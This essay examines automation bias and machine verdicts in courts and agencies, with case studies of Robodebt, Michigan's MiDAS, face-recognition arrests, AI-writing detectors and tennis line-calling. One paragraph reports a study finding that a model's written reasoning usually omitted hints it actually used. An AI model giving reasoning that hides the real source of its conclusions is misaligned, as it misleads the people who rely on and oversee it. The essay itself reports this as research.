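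The wording of an AI's hedge can affect how often people defer to it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. First-person hedges would be an easy improvement if models hedged only when they were likely to be wrong. But many models don't, and hedging on correct answers would lead officials to reject good advice.

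All of these participants were laypeople. Judges have training, a reputation to protect and the power to ask for more evidence, but numbers can still mislead them. In an experiment by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001), American federal magistrate judges read about a seriously injured man and decided on damages. Those who first ruled on a meritless motion claiming the case was worth less than $75,000 awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. This doesn't show how a judge would respond to "90 per cent confident", but it is a reason not to assume that legal training protects against a misleading figure.

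### Showing people the reasoning

Many language models now display steps of reasoning, or a summary of them, before an answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages unjustified deference. Steps such as "I revise that assumption" resemble a person thinking, so users find it natural to treat the model as something that could judge for them. According to the paper, deference becomes likely when users also believe that the model is better informed or more intelligent than they are, since people do not defer to everyone who thinks.

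A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic put hints to the answers in test questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. A judge who read such reasoning would see a plausible argument from the evidence but not the real source of the conclusion.

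Lack and colleagues ran no new experiment for their paper, and they describe the evidence on general use as largely anecdotal. Their best support comes from medicine, where studies have found that explanations make doctors give more weight to AI advice but don't necessarily make them better at rejecting wrong advice. In one study they cite, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts decided that "the model must know something I don't". In an experiment, Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones. Trust fell among people who checked the citations, but some people, like many of the Indian law students, check only sometimes.

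Experience may offer some protection against automation bias. Lack and colleagues cite experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations, some of them written by a language model, increased this bias among laypeople, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Judges may likewise be better at resisting a model's wrong advice about contract law, which they know well, than about DNA, on which they are closer to laypeople.

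A judge can check some of a model's reasons against the evidence, so Lack and colleagues go too far for courts in wanting to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. The risk is that a judge will accept the model's argument because it reads well.

Few experiments have studied sitting judges who decide cases with a language model's advice. The nearest evidence comes from law students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned upper-level students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools saved time and improved the quality of the work on most tasks. But students who used o1-preview handed in more invented material than students without AI, while those who used Vincent, which retrieves real legal sources, handed in about as much. The students produced the documents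 under their own names, so at least some had not caught the model's mistakes.

### Rules for overriding

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required written warnings about the limits of risk scores. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who considered 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed the participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions, and participants became no better at identifying who would reoffend. Telling them plainly that the tool was not very accurate did not help either. Judges might take a warning from a higher court more seriously than these participants did, but the result gives the court's approach little support.

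Another rule requires officials to give reasons for an override. Its effect depends on how much work that takes. In Kentucky, a judge could satisfy the rule by saying "flight risk" over the phone. Requiring a full written justification would discourage careless overrides but also justified ones, because agreeing with the machine would take no extra work. An agency could avoid this bias by also requiring reasons for a sample of agreements. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that a useful form would have officials name the relevant fact the algorithm lacked.

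Under a third rule, officials record their own verdict before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar methods, which made people wait for the advice or ask for it, on participants whose task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less, and they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. In court, the rule would also keep the judge's first verdict independent of the machine's, which makes agreement between them informative, and the court could see exactly which decisions the machine changed. But it would save the judge no time, and a judge who has already put a verdict in writing may be reluctant to change it.

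Institutions could also show the verdict only in cases where it helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to use a randomised trial to learn which kinds of cases benefit when the judge sees the recommendation. They propose a stricter test for replacing the judge, requiring the recommendation to do better than the judge even under the least favourable assumptions about unobserved outcomes.

Greater public scrutiny does not seem to be a substitute for such rules. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so the added deference did not make their decisions noticeably better.

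### Can human oversight work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm. Some forbid decisions made only by machines, some require that officials have discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes from the research that people cannot reliably perform these functions. He thinks the policies also do harm, because they make it seem acceptable to use faulty algorithms and let agencies and developers shift the blame to the official who signed the decision.

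He proposes that an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the form of oversight it plans. The public could then review the proposal and reject it before the agency adopted it.

The best evidence against a sweeping version of Green's claim comes from a child protection hotline. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. A technical fault made the system display wrong scores for some families, and the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They probably noticed because they could see other information about the family. These errors were easier to catch because the score disagreed with records on the same screen.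 A score that is wrong because the records are wrong would be much harder to catch.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price reply differently in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that lawmakers often add a person without thinking about what the person is for, but point out that correcting errors is only one role. A person may also be there to give reasons, treat someone with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down. An official who cannot improve on a fraud program's accuracy could still hear a claimant's explanation before her payments stop. This reply supports the duty to give a hearing, but it does not justify a law that relies on the official to catch the program's mistakes.

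Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. A caseworker who cannot see the bank records lacks the relevant information. An agency can test its overseers by adding files with deliberately wrong verdicts to their normal work and counting how many they catch. Airports already test security staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage.

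## What happened when institutions took the machine's word

Several institutions have acted on a machine's output in thousands of cases, and investigators have since examined what happened. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts for people who had received benefits, and Michigan's MiDAS software decided who had committed unemployment fraud. American police have arrested people whom face-search software picked out, and universities have penalised students whose essays a detector classified as written by AI. In tennis, players and officials mostly accept electronic line calls as final.

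| | What the machine put out | Confidence stated | Who had to disprove it | How errors came to light | Error rate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A debt in dollars | None | The benefit recipient | Appeals, lawsuits, a Royal Commission | Nobody measured it; the government cancelled every debt based on averaging |
| MiDAS | A finding of fraud | None known | The claimant | Appeals, a lawsuit, a state review | 93 per cent of the first 22,427 findings reviewed |
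| Face searches | A list of similar faces | A similarity score | The arrested person | Alibis and other defence evidence | Unknown; more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the US |
| AI-writing detectors | The share of a text that looks AI-written | A percentage that readers mistook for confidence | The student | Appeals, an ombudsman, a court | Unknown |
| Tennis line-calling | "Out", or a picture of the bounce | None | At Wimbledon, nobody can challenge it | Camera tests, and players who see gross errors | An average of 2.6 to 3.6 mm |

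### Debts and frauds made by averaging

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services took people's yearly income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had declared while on benefits. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that anyone whose figures differed received a letter asking them to disprove a debt or pay it.

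Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Her $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each fortnight she claimed. The calculation would give the same result for a man who earned $500 every fortnight, claimed benefits for the same 13 and hid his wages.

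According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the department had the power to demand payslips from others, but recipients often had to find for themselves payslips and bank statements from years earlier.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled for recipients in several cases, finding that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so the rulings helped only the people who had brought those cases. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA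 (2024). The minister Bill Shorten said that the Federal Court case had identified 433,000 people (quoted in Coade 2023).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The preface to its report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". Although every debt was cancelled, some may have been correct, since some recipients had probably hidden income. Averaging gave the department no way to know which recipients had done so.

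Michigan made a similar mistake with MiDAS, which flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, according to the union newspaper article *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). A later, wider count found that 85 per cent of 40,195 findings the program made on its own were wrong. Part of the cause was a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the agency often accused people when the program lacked information it needed.

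The state also reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that, at an interim stage, reviewers had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 cases, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a worker's quarterly wages. The error rate was lower than in the fully automated cases, but this does not prove that staff caught half of the program's mistakes, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. Staff were still involved in thousands of cases that ended in false findings, as research on automation bias would predict.

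People whom Michigan's automated unemployment system accused of fraud could lose their benefits and owe a penalty of four times the disputed amount. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (OPEN MINDS, 2017) reports the state auditor's finding that many also missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had not notified them properly. Only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. The University of Michigan (2024) puts the number wrongly accused at about 40,000 and notes that they waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

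A very small test would have revealed the fault. If 85 per cent of findings are wrong and an agency thoroughly investigates ten at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that most of the ten will be wrong.

### A face with a score of 93

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant. An employee of the Jacksonville sheriff ran grainy surveillance photos through face-search software, which returned Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photo from a line-up. Police obtained a warrant on that basis and arrested him in August 2024, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

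Dillon sued in June 2026. His lawyers say in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* that police left important facts out of the warrant application: the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, Dillon had told police he had never been to the city, and a search of licence-plate cameras had found no trace of his car nearby. The police may dispute these allegations.

The software gave Dillon's photo a score of 93 per cent, which Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes as a similarity score. A similarity score measures how alike two images are on the developer's own scale, not the probability that they show the same man. Suppose a database holds ten million faces, and one innocent person in a million would score 93 or more against a particular photo. The search will find about ten innocent people. If the culprit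 is also in the database and scores as high, each of the eleven people found has about a 9 per cent chance of being him. If he is not in the database, everyone the search finds is innocent.

The line-up adds less evidence than it seems to, because the software has already chosen someone who resembles the culprit. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, which raises a 9 per cent probability to about 38 per cent. But if the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40 per cent of the time, the odds rise by only half, and the probability reaches only 13 per cent. An investigator who treats the match and the line-up as independent evidence counts the resemblance twice.

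Robert Williams's case in Detroit followed the same course. Police arrested him in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, after a search matched an old driving-licence photo of him to a still from the security video. The security contractor who picked him from the line-up had not seen the theft, only the video. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time if officers relied on it alone. His figure was an impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible for a tool that returns long lists of candidates, at most one of whom can be right.

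Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000. The settlement requires its police to have independent evidence before arresting anyone on the basis of a face match or a line-up that follows directly from one. That rule would have blocked Dillon's arrest two months later, but it binds only Detroit. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure that April after a face search and a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim described.

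The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* counts the known American cases of wrongful arrest after a face recognition search. Nobody publishes how many arrests follow these searches, so the share that are wrongful could be one in ten or one in 10,000.

### What "100 per cent AI" meant

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay that the AI detector in Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, scored at 100 per cent. *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, Australian Catholic University's staff guidance, explains that the percentage is the share of the text that the tool classifies as AI-written, with a claimed confidence of 98 per cent. Newby's score therefore meant that the detector had flagged the whole essay, not that it was certain he had cheated. If a student's natural style resembles a chatbot's,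 the detector will tend to make the same mistake in every paragraph, so a higher score may add little evidence of cheating.

Newby's professor, Micah Oelze, reported him. Newby denied using AI to write the essay and submitted results from two other detectors, which gave it a 0 per cent chance of being AI-written. The university's academic integrity officer then told Newby that Oelze had found him responsible, and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. But Oelze had expected the officer's team to decide for itself. He wrote to Newby that the system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again".

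In January 2026 a New York court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Marber (2026) held in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* that Oelze's email undermined the accusation, and that the university had failed to consider the other detectors' results and had denied Newby an adviser. The officer who issued the finding had also handled the appeal. The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate.

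The other detectors' results were weak evidence, because a family is unlikely to submit a result that supports the accusation. But they showed that such tools can contradict each other completely. Newsday reports that Oelze did not consider the score conclusive, but thought the essay too advanced for a first-year student and noticed that it cited works he had not assigned. The university could properly have weighed these points if it had also heard Newby's answer.

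Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI, and students had to prove their innocence, according to NDTV's *Australian University Caught Using AI To Wrongly Accuse Students Of Cheating*. The university told Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that it had immediately dismissed any that rested on its AI detector alone. Futurism, which quotes this reply, notes that students' accounts suggest dismissals were rarely so quick. The quarter is not the detector's error rate, because it includes referrals that did not involve the detector and leaves out innocent students who could not clear themselves. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

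The student ombudsman for England and Wales has also upheld complaints. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes one case in which the university had not properly considered the student's essay plans and found no misconduct when it looked again. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) reports that the University of Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025 because it was unreliable, and that Curtin University in Australia followed in January 2026.

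Universities have also won in court. GradPilot, a commercial website, lists one clear win for a student, two for schools and three pending cases in its *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), and reports that every decision depended on whether the procedure was fair. A university that gives students a proper hearing can therefore probably still use a detector, even if little is known about its accuracy.

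### In by one millimetre

Hawk-Eye, the best-known line-calling system, films a tennis ball with several cameras, combines their images to locate it in three dimensions, and calculates from its path where it touched the court. Hawk-Eye's *ELC How it Works* (2016) reports that in 2006 tests by the International Tennis Federation, the system's average error was 2.6 mm, measured against a high-speed camera on the court.

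ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026) sets out the requirements for a system to qualify for the top level. It must make every call correctly unless the ball lands within 5 mm of the line's edge. Its average error on any line may not exceed 5 mm, and no single error may exceed 10 mm. Testers assess it separately on hard courts, grass and clay. The system first runs in the background at a tournament, then makes live calls with line judges as a backup. In matches, a system that calls balls as they land may miss or clearly get wrong no more than one call in 12 hours of operation.

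Testing continues after approval. Officials can have the company fire balls near the lines and compare its system with a high-speed camera. They add the average error in millimetres, the number of errors above 10 mm and the number of wrong calls, divide the total by the square root of the number of shots and multiply by ten. The result must be below 10. Over 30 shots, a system with an average error of 3 mm and no errors above 10 mm passes with two wrong calls but needs further testing with three. A system that fails can receive a "strike", and three active strikes suspend its approval. The company must also report any change that might affect performance, after which the ITF can repeat the tests. None of the other four cases had comparable outside checks.

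At first, players could challenge a line judge's call, and Hawk-Eye's result was final. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Rafael Nadal challenged an "out" call on one of his shots. Hawk-Eye showed the ball in by 1 mm. Roger Federer was sure it had been out and asked the umpire to switch the machine off.

In *You cannot be serious!*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans used this call to criticise how tennis presents Hawk-Eye. They note that the company's website then gave an average error of 3.6 mm, but that the animation viewers saw looked like a record of exactly what had happened. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 4.5 mm. A ball shown 1 mm in would then have about a 41 per cent chance of having been out, if nothing else is known about it. The chance falls to 13 per cent at 5 mm and about 1 per cent at 10 mm. Collins and Evans stress that they did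 not know how the errors were really distributed. The ITF told them that its tests normally used 100 to 120 bounces, of which about a tenth landed within 5 mm of the line, so there was little evidence about the closest calls.

They proposed that broadcasters show the confidence of each call, and that tennis might replay points when the confidence fell below a level such as 99 per cent. On the same bell curve, that would mean replaying every point decided by a ball within about 10 mm of the edge. Hawk-Eye's inventor, Paul Hawkins, rejected the idea. He told IEEE Spectrum's *Hawkeye in the Crosshairs at Wimbledon Again* that nobody could have a trophy saying "We are 99.76 percent certain that Roger Federer won."

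Hawkins has a point, because a game needs a result and a random error is equally likely to hurt either player. Collins and Evans themselves think Hawk-Eye probably does better than a human umpire in most circumstances. They also see how tennis could remove the question of accuracy, by defining a ball as in whenever the machine calls it in. Cricket already does something similar with the bails, two small pieces of wood on top of the wicket. If the ball brushes the wicket but no bail falls, the batsman is not out, and nobody calls the bails inaccurate. A benefit agency cannot do this, because whether a claimant hid wages does not depend on what a program reports.

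Cricket also shows that an institution can defer to a machine and still allow for its margin of error. When a ball strikes the batsman's leg, the umpire must judge whether it would have hit the wicket, and Hawk-Eye projects its path. If the projection shows the ball only clipping the wicket, the umpire's original decision stands, whether it was out or not out. In a 2012 article listed on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, Collins and Evans argue that cricket uses the technology well and tennis uses it badly.

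By 2025 every event on the men's ATP Tour used automated line calls, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025). Wimbledon replaced its line judges that year and abolished players' challenges. BBC's *'Human error'* reports that in a fourth-round match, operators mistakenly switched off the system on part of the court for one game, and it missed three calls. Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing when her opponent's shot landed clearly out, but no call came, and she lost a game that she said had been "stolen" from her. The organisers apologised and removed the operators' ability to turn off the tracking, according to Sky Sports.

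The millimetre figures did not measure the risk of this kind of failure, just as a laboratory's DNA statistics do not measure the risk of mislabelled samples. Pavlyuchenkova noticed the failure at once because the ball was so far out. A call that was wrong by 2 mm would probably never be discovered, since no one on court has a better instrument. Collins and Evans noticed that television coverage of the 2008 Australian Open did not show ordinary replays of calls that Hawk-Eye had decided. Spectators may therefore trust line-calling partly because they rarely see evidence against it.

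### What separates tennis from the other cases

Outsiders measured the errors of professional tennis's system before the sport relied on it, whereas Australia and Michigan learned about their systems' errors from the people they had accused. Knowing the error rate is probably the most important difference, because it would have prevented most of the harm. An agency that knew 85 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong could not have defended sending them out.

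The burden of proof also matters. In the other four cases, an institution accused someone, who then had to produce the evidence, as sub-postmasters did with Horizon. In tennis, neither player is accused of anything. A wrong call takes a point from one player and gives it to the other, so the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, and choosing the more accurate source is enough. The argument for preemption is strongest in this situation.

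A small penalty can be worse than it looks if appealing it costs more than most people could pay. Adelphi ordered Newby only to attend a workshop, but EdScoop reported that clearing his name cost his family more than $100,000. Cheap appeals help the people who bring them, but Carney's rulings show that an institution can lose appeals for years without correcting its method. Tennis challenges were quick and easy, and since Wimbledon abolished them, players there have had no remedy for the rare gross error.

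Whether a system gave a confidence figure does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Robodebt failed and line-calling succeeded, and neither gave one. Face searches and AI detectors did give numbers, but these measured the similarity between faces and the share of a text flagged as AI-written, and officials could easily mistake them for the probability of guilt. None of the five systems gave officials a tested probability that a particular verdict was right. The cases are therefore strong evidence against deferring to untested output, but they cannot show how well institutions would do with confidence scores that outsiders had shown to be calibrated.

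These five cases are also a small and biased sample, because journalists, lawyers and commissions investigate failures and rarely examine programs that work correctly. Machines may well have a better overall record than these cases do. But some failures stay hidden. Hundreds of thousands of people had paid Robodebt demands before the government gave up the method, and when a recipient paid without complaint, nothing in the department's records showed that the debt was wrong.
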